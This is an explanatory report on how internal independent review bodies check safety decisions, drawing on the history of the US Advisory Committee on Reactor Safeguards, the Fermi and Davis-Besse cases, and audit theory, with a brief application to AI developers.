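# Can internal independent review bodies be made effective? Evidence from engineering, nuclear power and AI developers

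## What is an internal independent review body, and when is it effective?

An internal independent review body is a group that an organisation sets up to judge its own safety decisions. Its members do not answer to the people who make those decisions. Nuclear regulators, companies that run reactors, space agencies, mining companies and AI developers have created such bodies, under names such as advisory committee, safety review board or independent oversight department. Some sit for decades, while others disband after examining a single accident or launch. Members read the engineers' calculations, visit sites and question managers, then give their own judgement.

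Organisations create internal independent review bodies because the line managers who make most safety decisions are also responsible for the product, the schedule and the budget. Line managers make these decisions because they know the work best, but they face the consequences of a delay at once and may not face those of an overlooked hazard for years, if ever.

A review body stands between those managers and the state. *Independent Oversight* (Selting, 2018), a guideline of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), sorts the checks on a nuclear plant into four layers. In the first, workers check each other and assess their own performance. In the second, senior managers and specialist groups monitor the work without doing it themselves. The third layer is independent oversight, and the fourth is outsiders such as the national regulator. The regulator has the legal power to refuse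 permission to operate or take enforcement action, whatever the company thinks. A review body has only the powers its parent organisation gave it, and the parent can take them back unless a law protects them.

Internal review bodies and regulators depend on each other. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a good-practice guide by senior managers of the British nuclear industry, says that a credible internal function lets regulators do less low-level inspection, and that companies should expect their own reviewers to demand more than the regulator does. But a weak internal body does more harm where the regulator has cut back its own inspections.

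Corporate governance has a similar scheme, the Three Lines Model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies it to companies that train the most capable AI models. Managers who deliver the product are the first line, and staff who support and challenge them on risk are the second. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the organisation's risk controls work and reports to the board of directors, not to senior management. Schuett argues that the board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and rely on what the executives choose to tell them. The head of audit can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. A safety review board often has the narrower task of judging one decision, such as whether to restart a reactor, before anyone carries it out.

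Reviewers also have to stay out of the work they judge. Selting wants them to have no responsibility for the areas they assess and to leave the choice of remedy to the line, and the Safety Directors Forum adds that a reviewer who recently took part in a decision should hand its review to a colleague. Otherwise reviewers end up marking their own work. (Engineers go further and grade independence as technical, managerial or financial; a body can have one kind and lack another.)

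### How such bodies differ

A temporary body exists for one project, recovery or investigation, while a standing body has no end date. A plant under construction may have both kinds of oversight. WANO's *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024) describes an oversight group for the phase before start-up that works alongside a general oversight function, which also oversees the group. A temporary body can recruit the specialists its task requires, and its members don't need to worry about getting on with the same managers next year. But once it disbands, nobody remains to check whether those managers did what they promised. A standing body knows what managers promised before and can check whether they did it, but its members may grow used to how the organization works.

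A review body's power matters as much as its duration. Advisory power is the right to be heard before others make the decision. Stop authority is the right to block or delay an action until the body is satisfied. Many useful procedures fall between the two. British nuclear companies use one called concurrence, in which a manager asks the reviewers for their view before taking steps such as restarting a plant or approving a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). According to the Safety Directors Forum, the manager should take the reviewers' findings into account but remains responsible for the decision.

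An advisory body can also take its concerns to more senior managers. In Selting's scheme, reviewers whose concern has stalled first write formally to the responsible line manager and ask for a plan of action. If the answer is poor or late, they write to a more senior manager, and so on up to the chief executive. Both sides agree in advance what would settle the matter. This procedure can make it awkward for managers to ignore advice, but they can still do so. Stop authority prevents that, at least on paper. The argument against it is that managers may come to substitute the reviewers' approval for their own judgement, and that reviewers come to share responsibility for the schedule.

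The organisation must also decide whether to appoint insiders or outsiders. Insiders know which test results to ask for and which colleagues will answer candidly. Outsiders have less to lose by giving offence and are less likely to have absorbed the organisation's habits of thought, but they depend more on what others show them. Selting proposes a mixture, with enough permanent staff for the routine work, outside experts who join some assessments, and a committee of senior people from inside and outside the organisation to advise the top managers.

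Finally, a review body's effectiveness depends on who receives its findings. A body that reports to a project manager gets a quick response on small matters, but has no one else to report to when that manager is the problem. Selting favours reporting directly to the board or the most senior officers, so that the managers under review cannot change the findings before they arrive. Schuett concedes that this does not guarantee much, since senior executives find informal ways to influence even auditors who formally report to the board. Publishing the findings goes furthest, because outsiders can then compare the advice with what the organisation did. But it also gives managers a reason to keep embarrassing material from the reviewers, and some technical details are too sensitive to publish.

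### Effectiveness as a chain of four steps

Accountants have had to say what makes a reviewer good, and their answer is a useful start. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, cite a definition that DeAngelo gave in 1981: the quality of an audit is the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. A safety body needs a longer chain, because a report that nobody heeds prevents no accident, and because people often have the decisive facts in front of them without grasping what the facts mean. Four things have to happen:

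1. The body sees the problem, which means that the relevant facts reach it.
2. It recognises the problem, which means that its members understand the danger in those facts.
3. It says so, plainly, to someone who can change the decision.
4. That person acts on what it said.

If a backup pump vibrates during a test, internal review can fail to prevent a breakdown in four ways. The test report may never reach the reviewers. They may read it but not recognize the vibration as a warning. They may be worried but leave their concern out of the minutes. Or they may recommend a delay, and the manager may start the plant anyway. The pump fails in the same way in all four cases, but the remedies differ. The first requires access to information, the second expertise, the third independence and some courage, and the fourth authority. Selting gives a similar list based on practice: independence from the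 work, knowledge, the character to act when others do not, and line management's willingness to listen.

The body corrects a problem only if all four steps succeed in order, so the chance that it does is the product of each step's chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these chances for a real body.

| Case | Sees | Recognises | Says so | Managers act | Problems corrected |
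|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 25% |
| Managers act more often | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 45% |
| Members recognise more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 32% |
| Perfect reviewers, same managers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

At the starting point, the body corrects only a quarter of the problems, even though none of the four chances looks disastrous. Hiring better experts lifts the share to 32%. Getting managers to act on the advice lifts it to 45%, which is close to what perfect reviewers would achieve if managers ignored half their advice. Authority matters most here because it is the weakest step. If managers did whatever the body recommended, but its members recognised only one danger in three, the money would be better spent on expertise.

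The arithmetic doesn't account for the steps' effects on each other or for false alarms. Reviewers may stop giving advice that managers don't act on, and managers who fear a veto may show the reviewers less, so stop authority could raise the fourth figure and lower the first. A body that objected to everything would score very well in the table but be useless in practice, because managers would learn to discount its objections. Selting makes a milder version of this point, that an assessment with no positive findings is unlikely to have the influence its writers want.

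### Why shared assumptions matter

Suppose that designers leave a flaw in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the designers' mistakes, 20% of 10%, or 2% of cases, still have a flaw after review.

Now suppose that half the flaws come from an assumption the reviewer shares, for instance that a certain valve never sticks. These flaws occur in 5% of cases, and the reviewer misses all of them. The other half also occur in 5% of cases, and the reviewer misses a fifth of those, or 1% of all cases. Flaws now survive review in 6% of cases, three times the first figure, although the designers are the same and the reviewer is just as skilled on everything else.

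If designers leave flaws in a fraction *f* of cases, a fraction *s* of those flaws comes from assumptions the reviewer shares with them, and the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of the rest, then the fraction of cases that stay flawed is *f* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*). More skill lowers *m* but doesn't change *s*. When *f* is 10% and *s* is 50%, halving *m* from 20% to 10% reduces the fraction of cases that stay flawed from 6% to 5.5%, and reducing *m* to zero still leaves 5%.

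Adding a reviewer helps little unless the new reviewer differs from the first. A second reviewer with the same training and the same belief about valves reduces the 6% to 5.2%. One who does not share the belief, and who misses a fifth of all flaws independently of the first, reduces it to 1.2%. Nuclear engineers call this problem common mode failure: one cause defeats several safeguards that looked separate. Selting gives this as the reason for having several layers of oversight, with different people who have different perspectives and methods. He offers it as expert opinion on good practice, not as a measured result, so the size of *s* in real organisations remains an open question. That size is important because, in the invented example, even a modest overlap in beliefs can matter more than a large difference in diligence.

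### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Most of what the public knows about review bodies comes from accident inquiries, which over-represent the bodies' failures. Suppose a body faces fifty problems that would each cause an accident, and gets forty-five of them corrected. The other five cause accidents, and five inquiries each find that the body failed. Someone who read only those five reports would think the body worthless. Financial audits present the same difficulty, because a good audit produces no event comparable to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) gathered the views of auditors and investors, who agreed that restatements may be the most readily available signal of a poor audit.

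The forty-five successes leave little evidence. Engineers change a design, the machine runs, and nobody can prove that the old design would have failed. Managers who resented the delay can keep believing, perhaps correctly, that it was unnecessary.

A lack of objections is even harder to interpret, because a body that never objects may have fallen under the influence of the managers it reviews, or it may have had nothing to object to. The nuclear industry's guides differ on this. Selting lists a lack of disagreements among the warning signs of a weak oversight function. The Safety Directors Forum suggests counting the findings that managers reject and the findings that reviewers have to escalate, and says that both numbers should be close to zero where the reviewers are competent and the organisation welcomes them. The two views are compatible, because people may argue hard over a finding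 and then accept it. But both numbers will also be close to zero if reviewers raise only what managers want to hear.

Whether a lack of objections should worry an observer depends on how many decisions the body has reviewed and how many of them were bad. If 10% of decisions contain a serious flaw and a sound body objects to 80% of those, it has about a 66% chance of raising no objections in five reviews and a 19% chance in twenty. Twenty reviews without an objection would then be fair grounds for suspicion. If only 1% of decisions are flawed, the same body has about an 85% chance of raising no objections in twenty reviews, so the lack of objections is almost no evidence of a problem. Outsiders rarely know what share of the decisions are flawed.

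Safety records are not a reliable measure of a review body's effectiveness either, because a well-run plant with a weak review body can have a better record than a badly run plant with an excellent one. Aobdia describes the same problem in auditing, where measures based on a company's published accounts reflect both the auditor's work and the quality of the accounts the company prepared. He prefers the findings of government-mandated inspectors, who re-examine the audit itself and judge only the auditors' work. As a rough equivalent in safety, both nuclear guides recommend that people independent of the oversight function assess it from time to time, and both include a count of missed opportunities, meaning problems that an outside group identified and the internal reviewers did not. These counts give direct evidence about the first two steps of the chain, but only for problems that the outsiders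 found.

The best evidence for the later steps is a documented case in which managers changed a decision after the body objected to it. One such case shows that all four steps worked at least once, and it is stronger evidence if the change was expensive or caused delays. Recorded dissent is weaker evidence because it proves only that the reviewers spoke. It is still valuable if they recorded it before anyone knew the outcome, because hindsight cannot have improved it. Tracking what happened to recommendations gives broader evidence than either, provided that someone records which ones managers refused and why, and later checks whether managers carried out the ones they accepted. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, because reviewers can raise it by asking for less.

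## How did nuclear regulators use expert committees to check themselves?

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of encouraging private companies to build nuclear reactors and making sure those reactors were safe. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, recount that members of Congress had considered creating two agencies, but so few people understood reactors that the two would have competed for the same staff. Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill nuclear power before it got started, and many people at the AEC agreed.

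The AEC already had a committee to check its work. It had set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, in June 1947, when the government owned every American reactor. Teller thought reactors could not be made safe by trial and error, as machines usually were, because an accident could endanger a city. So the committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and build in something to prevent it. Members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse, and if they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. One engineer resigned after the first meeting. He believed that safeguards should be based on operating experience, though almost none existed yet.

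Teller's friends called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The commissioners wanted its opinion on hazards, but not on how to weigh those hazards against the AEC's other aims. In 1953 the AEC merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The ACRS's members were part-time consultants who soon had more reactor proposals than they could handle, so in 1955 the AEC created its own hazards staff, in a division that also promoted the civilian use of atomic energy.

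### The Fermi dispute of 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and other firms led by the president of Detroit Edison, asked the AEC for permission to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes fuel at least as fast as it uses it. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

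Engineers had little experience with such reactors. In experiments on a small breeder in Idaho, with less than a fiftieth of the planned output, the chain reaction sped up under some conditions as the core grew hotter, instead of slowing down as it would in a reactor that is easy to control. In November 1955, part of the Idaho reactor's core melted during a test after a misunderstanding led the operator to use the slower of two shutdown methods.

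ACRS members had been studying the Detroit plans for more than a year when their chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC's general manager on 6 June 1956. The members had "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public, though they had seen nothing to show that it would be unsafe. They asked for experiments on how the reactor would respond to heat, and on whether its containment (the gastight building around it) would survive a meltdown. They also urged the AEC to put more effort into a larger experimental breeder due in 1959. They doubted that the answers would arrive before the company wanted to start the reactor.

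The letter was unanimous, but the members' opinions varied. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on the project, told the AEC's staff that he was about 95% confident that the experiments would settle the matter, but that some colleagues were only 50% confident. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site first, whatever the experiments showed. Brooks explained that a prototype mattered because new technology always surprises its designers, often through details that look trivial, and testing the known problems one by one does not reveal the unknown ones. He thought that the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the commissioners to make an informed decision about how much of it to accept.

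On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee to win more money for research. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC.

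Anderson demanded the letter. The AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and he had it sent back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused. Its officials argued that advisers would be less frank if they expected their letters to be published, and that outsiders would misread a letter that was part of a long discussion with the company.

That discussion led the company to promise in July that it would carry out many of the tests the ACRS had recommended. The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about what the safety problems were, but were more hopeful about solving them. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit they called conditional. It let the company build the reactor but not run it until the safety questions were answered. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily let construction begin so early.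 Murray voted against the permit, and his colleagues declined to mention the split in the press release.

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. McCullough was much less troubled, and told his members that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the permit to the experiments. Both had a point. The ACRS got most of the research it wanted, but its most cautious members did not get their prototype, and it is harder to refuse an operating licence to a company that has already spent its money on the site. The committee's concern had reached the decision-makers intact, but the public and its representatives had no way to check what the decision-makers did with it.

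The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the plant again in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), which concerned an application to run the finished reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat. In October 1966, after the company had begun to raise the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, but it was the sort of surprise that Brooks had predicted.

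### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson directed the Joint Committee's staff to study how the AEC licensed reactors, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill based on their work. He then attached it to the Price–Anderson bill, which the AEC badly wanted. The Price–Anderson bill would protect reactor owners against the cost of a catastrophic accident, and General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on one large plant without that protection. The AEC's general manager still disliked Anderson's additions but advised the commissioners to accept them, and they did.

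The new law made the ACRS a statutory body of up to fifteen members and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor. It also made the committee's reports public unless they contained classified material.

Once the committee had statutory status, the AEC could no longer dissolve or reorganise it if its advice became inconvenient. When Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, it moved the ACRS intact to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The committee's letters also began to go to more senior officials. The Fermi letter had gone to the general manager, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), a report on a test reactor in Ohio, went to the AEC's chairman. However, the agency under review still chose the committee's members.

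Mandatory review meant that the AEC could not bypass the ACRS in an awkward case. But it also overloaded the committee's part-time experts with routine work, because the AEC read the law as covering every change to an existing licence. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University report by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), describes how Congress corrected this in 1962 by having the committee review licence changes only when the AEC thought it advisable. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, had instead proposed letting the committee itself decide which reviews to decline. If the AEC's staff could choose, he said, people would have reason to doubt that the committee was an effective check on them.

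Publication of its advice probably increased the committee's influence the most. The AEC could still reject the advice, but would now have to do so in public. In 1959, for instance, the ACRS would not say that a reactor planned for Piqua, Ohio, was free of undue hazard unless it had a stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one.

The AEC had warned that publication would make members less candid or discourage people from serving. The Joint Committee's staff replied that experts were unlikely to change the substance of their findings because strangers might read them. A dispute eight years later over pressure vessels, the thick steel containers that hold a reactor's core, gave some evidence on this question. Manufacturers held that a vessel could not burst, so nobody designed plants to withstand a burst. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the sequel to the earlier history,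 describes how the ACRS came to doubt the manufacturers' claim. Engineers had kept ordinary boilers safe by inspecting them regularly, but they did not do this for reactor vessels and did not yet know how years of radiation would affect the steel.

The doubts became urgent in 1965 over a second reactor at Dresden, Illinois, which would be the largest the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a nuclear physicist who became the committee's longest-serving member (Starr, 1982, *Fission Decisions*) and later wrote a history of reactor safety, pressed the company on what would happen if the vessel broke. The members could not agree on whether a massive rupture was possible. They compromised by approving the plant, which was far from any big city, and sending the AEC a public letter asking for better inspection and for designs that would limit the damage if a vessel failed.

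They worded it carefully, calling the probability "very low". The AEC nevertheless attached its own reassuring statement, which it had never done before, and manufacturers were furious. One anonymous industry representative complained that companies had to prove things while committee members could "just think, opine". The ACRS had no power to stop anything, but it kept pressing, and in 1967 it got the AEC's staff to issue detailed criteria for making, inspecting and testing vessels, over the industry's objections. So publication had not silenced the committee, although it may have softened its tone.

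### Three temporary bodies

The ACRS's next concern was a core meltdown. Reactor fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. By 1966 members feared that in the new, larger reactors a molten core could break out of the containment building. They considered writing another public letter, but instead the AEC appointed a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a former ACRS member. Many of the task force's other members came from reactor manufacturers and the AEC's laboratories.

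The AEC asked Ergen's group how well emergency cooling could prevent a meltdown and what would happen if it failed. The group reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was very unlikely and that the cooling systems were reliable, though manufacturers could improve them. But it accepted that if the cooling failed, the containment might fail too. Until then the AEC had treated containment as a last barrier that would hold whatever happened inside. Now the public's protection rested mainly on preventing a meltdown, which depended on emergency cooling. Some members of the group worked for the companies that designed the cooling systems, so its reassurance about those systems is weak evidence, but its admission about containment is stronger because it was unwelcome to the same companies.

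Then, in small-scale tests in Idaho on a mock-up of a reactor with a broken pipe, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without cooling the core. In 1971 the AEC asked a task force of its own staff to decide whether the existing emergency cooling systems were acceptable and what standard they should meet. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser and former ACRS chairman, led it. In June the AEC adopted interim criteria based on the task force's work. The best known required the manufacturers' approved calculations to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would get no hotter than 2,300°F in such an accident.

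Critics challenged the criteria, and the AEC held public hearings that ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of scientists critical of the AEC, cross-examined the agency's witnesses and used the agency's internal papers against it. The hearings revealed that engineers on the AEC's own staff and in its laboratories did not trust the calculations. Before the criteria came out, two of the staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had told Hanauer's task force that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license plants on that basis.

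At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and set stricter rules for the calculations, though the critics had wanted more. The dissenters had raised the problem inside the agency in 1971, but the AEC did not answer them in public until cross-examination by outsiders forced it to. A task force drawn entirely from the staff could hear its colleagues' doubts without the public learning of them.

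The NRC's own first big test of this kind concerned an estimate of the chance of a serious reactor accident. The estimate appeared in the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. The AEC had commissioned the study from a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident. The study's executive summary, the only part that most people read, compared the danger with that of events such as meteorite strikes. After criticism from scientists and Congress, the NRC in 1977 asked a Risk Assessment Review Group to judge the study and advise on how to use its methods.

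Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group of seven. The NRC had chosen members who were unlikely to share the same assumptions. They included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study, Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's safety research. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it also found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and it could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It judged that the summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse.

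In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, an accident the Lewis group had not predicted. But the group had persuaded the NRC to disown the most quotable part of its own study, and the group's conclusions were harder to dismiss because both a critic and an industry scientist had signed them.

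### Does the ACRS slow licensing, or find what the staff miss?

All three groups dissolved, but the ACRS continued. When a company now applies to build a reactor, the NRC's staff write a draft safety evaluation, and the ACRS discusses it at a meeting that is usually at least partly open to the public. The committee then publishes a report with any recommendations. The staff have to respond in writing, and the commissioners settle any disagreement.

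The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade body, says the committee's reviews are lengthy, often repeat work the NRC staff have already done, and put a heavy burden on companies for little gain in safety. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom is a former NRC chairman, tested the claim that the reviews are lengthy on sixteen approvals for new reactors since 2000. For each approval, they compared the months between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's report with the length of the whole process, from the NRC's acceptance of the application to its approval.

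| Type of approval | Number | Months from staff draft to ACRS report | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit (approves a location) | 6 | 2.4 on average | 5.3% |
| Combined licence (to build and operate) | 8 | 2.5 on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit, Hermes reactor | 1 | 3.1 | 12.7% |
| Construction permit, Hermes 2 reactor | 1 | 1.4 | 9.8% |

These shares are small, but they include only the wait for the committee's report. They leave out the earlier subcommittee meetings, of which one Texas application needed 22, and the time that staff and applicants spend preparing for the committee, for which there are no public figures. Bowen and colleagues divided the committee's annual budget by its number of reports and got $183,000 to $245,000 per report. This excludes the unrecorded costs to staff and applicants, which they think may be at least as large. However, abolishing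 the review might not save every month in the table, because the staff often took nearly as long to finish their evaluation when the committee had asked for nothing.

The delay also varied between permits, which the averages don't show. In five of the six site permits, the ACRS recommended no action. In the sixth, at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, members wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the river, so the staff asked the applicant for further analysis. That review took 16% to 24% of the total time, far more than the average. A critic could say this was too long a delay for one extra calculation, while a defender could say the review took longest where members found a problem to address.

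The ACRS's reviews of new designs are better evidence of its value. It wrote 27 reports on a small reactor by the company NuScale between 2016 and 2020. It concluded that the design was safe enough to build but named several problems it wanted to revisit. One was that water low in boron, an element that absorbs neutrons, might reach the core after a shutdown and let the chain reaction restart. When NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, it had changed the design to address the problems the committee had raised. The staff or the company might have fixed them anyway. But these changes are more convincing evidence than the committee's acceptance rate, which Bowen and colleagues also cite. The NRC fully carried out or planned to carry out about 85% of the committee's recommendations in 2023, and the rest in part.

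The two Hermes permits suggest the opposite. The reactors were of the same type, and the ACRS asked for no changes to the staff's evaluation in either case, although it did list issues to settle before operation. Bowen and colleagues themselves doubt that every further copy of an approved design needs a review. They and the committee's critics both want it to concentrate on what is new, but they disagree about who should decide what counts as new.

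In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to cut the staff and functions of its advisory committee, the ACRS, to the legal minimum, and to have it review only licensing issues that are truly novel and noteworthy. He did not say who would decide which issues qualify. Citing the order, the NRC then excused two power plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from the committee review that its own rules require before a plant gets a longer licence. The lost reviews may not matter much in themselves, because the process had become routine. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 such extensions, all after a committee review. Bowen and colleagues object more to a regulator excusing itself from its own rules than to fewer reviews.

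Several reform proposals would let the commissioners choose which applications the ACRS reviews. There is a case for this, because the commissioners are responsible for the agency's schedule and budget. But they would rely on advice from the technical staff, who might prefer that nobody re-examine their work, an objection Kennedy raised in 1962. The commissioners are also under more political pressure than they used to be. The White House has dismissed one without giving a cause, and others have told Congress they fear the same. Bowen and colleagues would rather revive a plan the NRC proposed to Congress in 1975, under which only the ACRS could decide to skip a review.

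The president can by order limit the ACRS to its statutory duties, but the 1957 law still requires the committee to report publicly on every new power reactor. If Congress repealed that requirement without replacing it, the same order would allow the NRC to license a whole generation of unfamiliar reactors without consulting the committee on any of them.

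## Have review bodies worked inside companies that run reactors?

The ACRS does most of its work on a reactor before the reactor opens. After that, the licensee (the company that holds the operating licence and is legally responsible for safety) decides what to repair, what to postpone and when to restart. American licensees have had up to three internal groups to check these decisions.

### Three review groups at an American plant

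The plant operations review committee, made up of the plant's own staff, examines proposed tests and changes to equipment and procedures. NRC's *Standard Review Plan, 13.4 Operational Review* (1981), which the regulator's staff used to judge licence applications, required these reviews to draw on several disciplines and the results to go to management. The members know the machinery well, but they work for the managers whose plans they review, so the committee is not independent.

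The second group, which many companies call a nuclear safety review board, is based away from the plant and meets only from time to time. Its members are usually senior people from outside the operating staff, often with a few hired consultants, and they report to the company's top managers. They look into licence violations and unusual events. They also read the minutes of the other review groups and check that managers have carried out those groups' recommendations.

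After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's staff proposed a third body, the independent safety engineering group (ISEG), starting with new plants. A commissioner asked how it would relate to the two groups that plants already had. Denton (1980), the head of reactor regulation, replied in *Independent Safety Engineering Group* with a table of each group's duties. The table listed three jobs that neither existing group had: assessing how well the plant's staff performed, judging whether the plant's quality assurance worked, and learning from the experience of similar reactors.

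The NRC wanted an ISEG to have at least five full-time engineers. They would work at the plant, because they needed daily contact with the operators, but would report to a senior technical executive elsewhere who had no responsibility for producing power. They would summarise their work for management at least once a month. Their role would be only advisory, because Denton thought that signing off on decisions would draw them into the operating organisation. The NRC also required little experience. An engineer with a degree and two years in the field, one of them in nuclear work, could qualify. Such an engineer might find it hard to contradict a plant manager with twenty years' experience.

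### What the reviewers at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. When they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped over because the steel around it had corroded away. Water had leaked through the crack, and the boric acid in it, which operators add to help control the chain reaction, had eaten through all 6.63 inches of the lid. This left only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. GAO (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, described this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

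NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes the warning signs. From late 1998, boric acid dust clogged the coolers that chill the air around the reactor, and workers had to clean them 17 times in about six months. At times they also had to change the filters on a radiation monitor daily, when those filters had normally lasted a month. A change to some relief-valve piping was releasing steam into the building, which at first gave staff a plausible explanation. But after they reversed it in May 1999, the coolers needed 11 more cleanings. The filters also began to collect a reddish-brown powder, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak. During the refuelling outages of 1996, 1998 and 2000, staff found boric acid on the reactor's lid, and each time the company restarted the plant without evaluating what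 the acid might be doing to the steel.

In 2001 the company's review board remarked that an active leak of reactor coolant was clogging the coolers. The plant's staff already knew this, and the NRC task force gave the board little credit for repeating it. The useful questions were where the leak was and what the acid in the coolant was touching.

The board had little chance to find out for itself, because it was not usually at the plant during refuelling outages, when people can inspect the lid. Lew Myers, the chief operating officer of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, said at a public meeting in August 2002 that the board met routinely, but that the company did not usually bring it in during outages because everyone was too busy (transcript, NRC 2002).

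The quality assurance auditors did review the 2000 outage. They praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. But the cleaning crew had lost its equipment after one day, and some managers knew that acid remained. The auditors were independent of the engineers on the organisation chart, but they got all their information from the engineers. They relied on the engineers' written report and had not looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or viewed the videotapes of it.

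Davis-Besse also had an ISEG, which the company created after the plant lost a backup water supply in 1985. The group first reported to the nuclear engineering manager, and the company did not move it under the director of nuclear assurance until 1993. In August 1999 the group reviewed the search for the leak. It judged the overall response appropriate but found that nobody was taking responsibility for the leakage procedure, and it questioned how the staff had classified the leak. The task force found no improvements that resulted from this review. At the next outage, the staff searched for leaks less thoroughly than before.

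The group also had a chance to object when managers wanted to delay cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid. Engineers had first proposed the openings in 1990 so that people could inspect and clean the lid properly. Managers cancelled the plan, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. Before the 2000 outage they asked the ISEG whether another delay was acceptable. Its members asked whether the company was sure it could not do the work sooner, and then agreed to the delay. One of FirstEnergy's investigators told the NRC that the reviewers had evidently "felt uneasy". Jack Grobe, who chaired the meeting for the NRC, concluded that even the ISEG had been focused on production. That may be a little harsh, since engineers who can only advise have less reason to hold out against a deferral that everyone expects. But the group left no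 clear objection on record, even though it already had the power to record one.

In 2000 the company disbanded the group and gave its work to quality assurance, whose auditors then wrote the favourable report on that year's outage.

Lack of expertise was a larger problem than any of these reporting lines. Engineers at the plant, other companies and the NRC all assumed that the reactor lid was hot enough to dry boric acid into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that the acid in solution could corrode about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew of them. An NRC inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in 2000 and did not tell his supervisor. Outside reviewers had noted the plant's long history of leaks but had not recognized what the signs meant together. This was a common mode failure, in which separate checks fail for the same reason, so another board of experienced nuclear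 managers might well have failed too.

The company had evidence against the assumption. In 1998 boric acid had badly corroded a set of steel nuts on one of its valves and dissolved one nut completely. The staff who investigated learned that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion. The task force thought that, knowing this, the company should have discovered the damage to the lid by the spring of 2000. The NRC had invented the ISEG to do this kind of work, comparing the plant's past experience with its present symptoms.

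Better advice might not have been enough, because the managers had already ignored some good advice. In 1999 quality assurance staff told them that investigations of problems were poor and that the same problems kept coming back. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers told the NRC. The company also had fewer people to act on advice, as the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001. The engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation over the same period.

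FirstEnergy's own account matched much of this. In April the plant's vice-president, Bergendahl, sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a report on the causes of the corrosion (*Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, 2002). In August the company's investigators told the NRC why people had failed to find it. They blamed a focus on production set by management and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required.

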